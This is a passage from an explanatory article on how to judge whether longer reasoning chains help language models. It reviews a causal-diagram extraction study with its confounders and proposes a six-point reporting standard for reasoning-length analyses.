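To show test-time scaling, the researchers would have to vary the reasoning length of one trained VaLR model, for instance by allowing 2, then 4, then 8 steps on every question. They could then repeat the test on the version without alignment. If alignment is what lets a model benefit from longer reasoning, the aligned version's accuracy should rise more steeply as the number of steps increases.

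Each extra step in VaLR adds both text and 16 latent tokens. Adding written steps without latent tokens would show whether any gain comes from further reasoning or from the image information that the latent tokens repeat. Comparing the results with direct answers from the same model would then show whether the reasoning chain helps at all.

### A cautious reading of a rising curve

The second case uses only text, and its conclusion is much more modest. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) took 292 academic papers, each built around a diagram of causes and effects, and asked ten models to reconstruct the diagram from the text alone. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of a model's diagram is valid with how much of the original it recovers.

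Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average score of 0.535. When Saklad and colleagues sorted its answers into quartiles by reasoning length, the average rose from 0.50 in the shortest quartile to 0.58 in the longest. Each quartile has only 73 papers, and scores vary widely from paper to paper. The margin of error on the 0.08 difference is therefore about 0.065, so the rise is just larger than chance would easily explain. But the correlation across all the papers is only 0.096 (p = 0.101), so length accounts for less than 1% of the variation in scores.

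Among the six models in this analysis, only Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 had statistically significant correlations, at 0.168 and 0.163. On the MATH-500 problems, however, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell sharply with length. Since the same model's curve can fall on one task and rise slightly on another, its direction on one task doesn't show how well the model uses long reasoning in general.

#### Confounders in both directions

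Some papers state nearly every cause and effect in the diagram, while others leave many of them out. Scores on the least explicit papers are about half those on the most explicit. An explicit paper also gives a model more relationships to write about, so explicitness could raise both reasoning length and score.

In the sensitivity check, if explicit papers score 0.25 higher than the others, their share would have to rise by 32 percentage points between the shortest and longest quartiles to explain the whole 0.08. That shift would be large but not impossible.

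Longer papers tend to be more explicit, which may contribute to this bias, but probably only slightly. Claude scored only 0.02 higher on the longest quarter of the papers than on the shortest quarter. Even if paper length completely determined reasoning length, it would explain only a quarter of the rise.

The size of the diagram may have the opposite effect. Diagrams with more connections score slightly lower (correlation −0.175) and probably take more reasoning to reconstruct. Because one factor would raise the curve and the other would lower it, a rising curve isn't enough to tell whether longer reasoning helped.

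The reported lengths can also be misleading. The study lists DeepSeek-R1's median reasoning length as 22,000 tokens, but its histogram shows most chains between 2,000 and 7,000. The larger number may be a count of characters, which would be about 5,500 tokens. Counting characters instead of tokens would hardly change how one model's chains rank by length. Some of QwQ's longest chains consisted partly of repeated small formatting changes, so their length was not a sign of more reasoning about the paper.

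Saklad and colleagues conclude that reasoning length is "not a reliable predictor of performance", and their data support this well. They also write that extended reasoning provides some benefit, which goes a little further than the quartile comparison can show. They did not manipulate reasoning length, and they prompted every model to reason before answering.

### A reporting standard

Readers could judge most length analyses if papers reported six things:

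1. **Several samples per question.** Five or more answers from the same model at the same settings make it possible to compare long and short chains for the same question.
2. **Groups fixed in advance.** The researcher chooses the number of groups, the rule for the boundaries and the unit of length before looking at accuracy.
3. **Intervals.** Each group needs its number of answers and a 95% interval. With several answers per question, the interval should come from resampling whole questions.
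4. **Truncation rates.** The paper states the output cap and the share of answers in each group that reached it.
5. **Task and difficulty make-up.** A small table gives the share of each task and difficulty level in every group, with difficulty labels that don't come from the answers under study.
6. **Paired direct answers.** The same model answers the same questions directly, and accuracy with a chain comes from runs that the researcher did not use to sort the questions.

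Fixed groups, intervals and truncation rates take almost no extra work once a test run exists, and reporting the make-up of the groups requires only suitable labels. Repeated samples and direct answers need new runs. Sampling five reasoned and five direct answers to each of 1,000 questions means generating 10,000 answers, although the direct ones are usually short. A paper that claims only that length predicts errors can skip the direct answers, but it should test the prediction on new questions.
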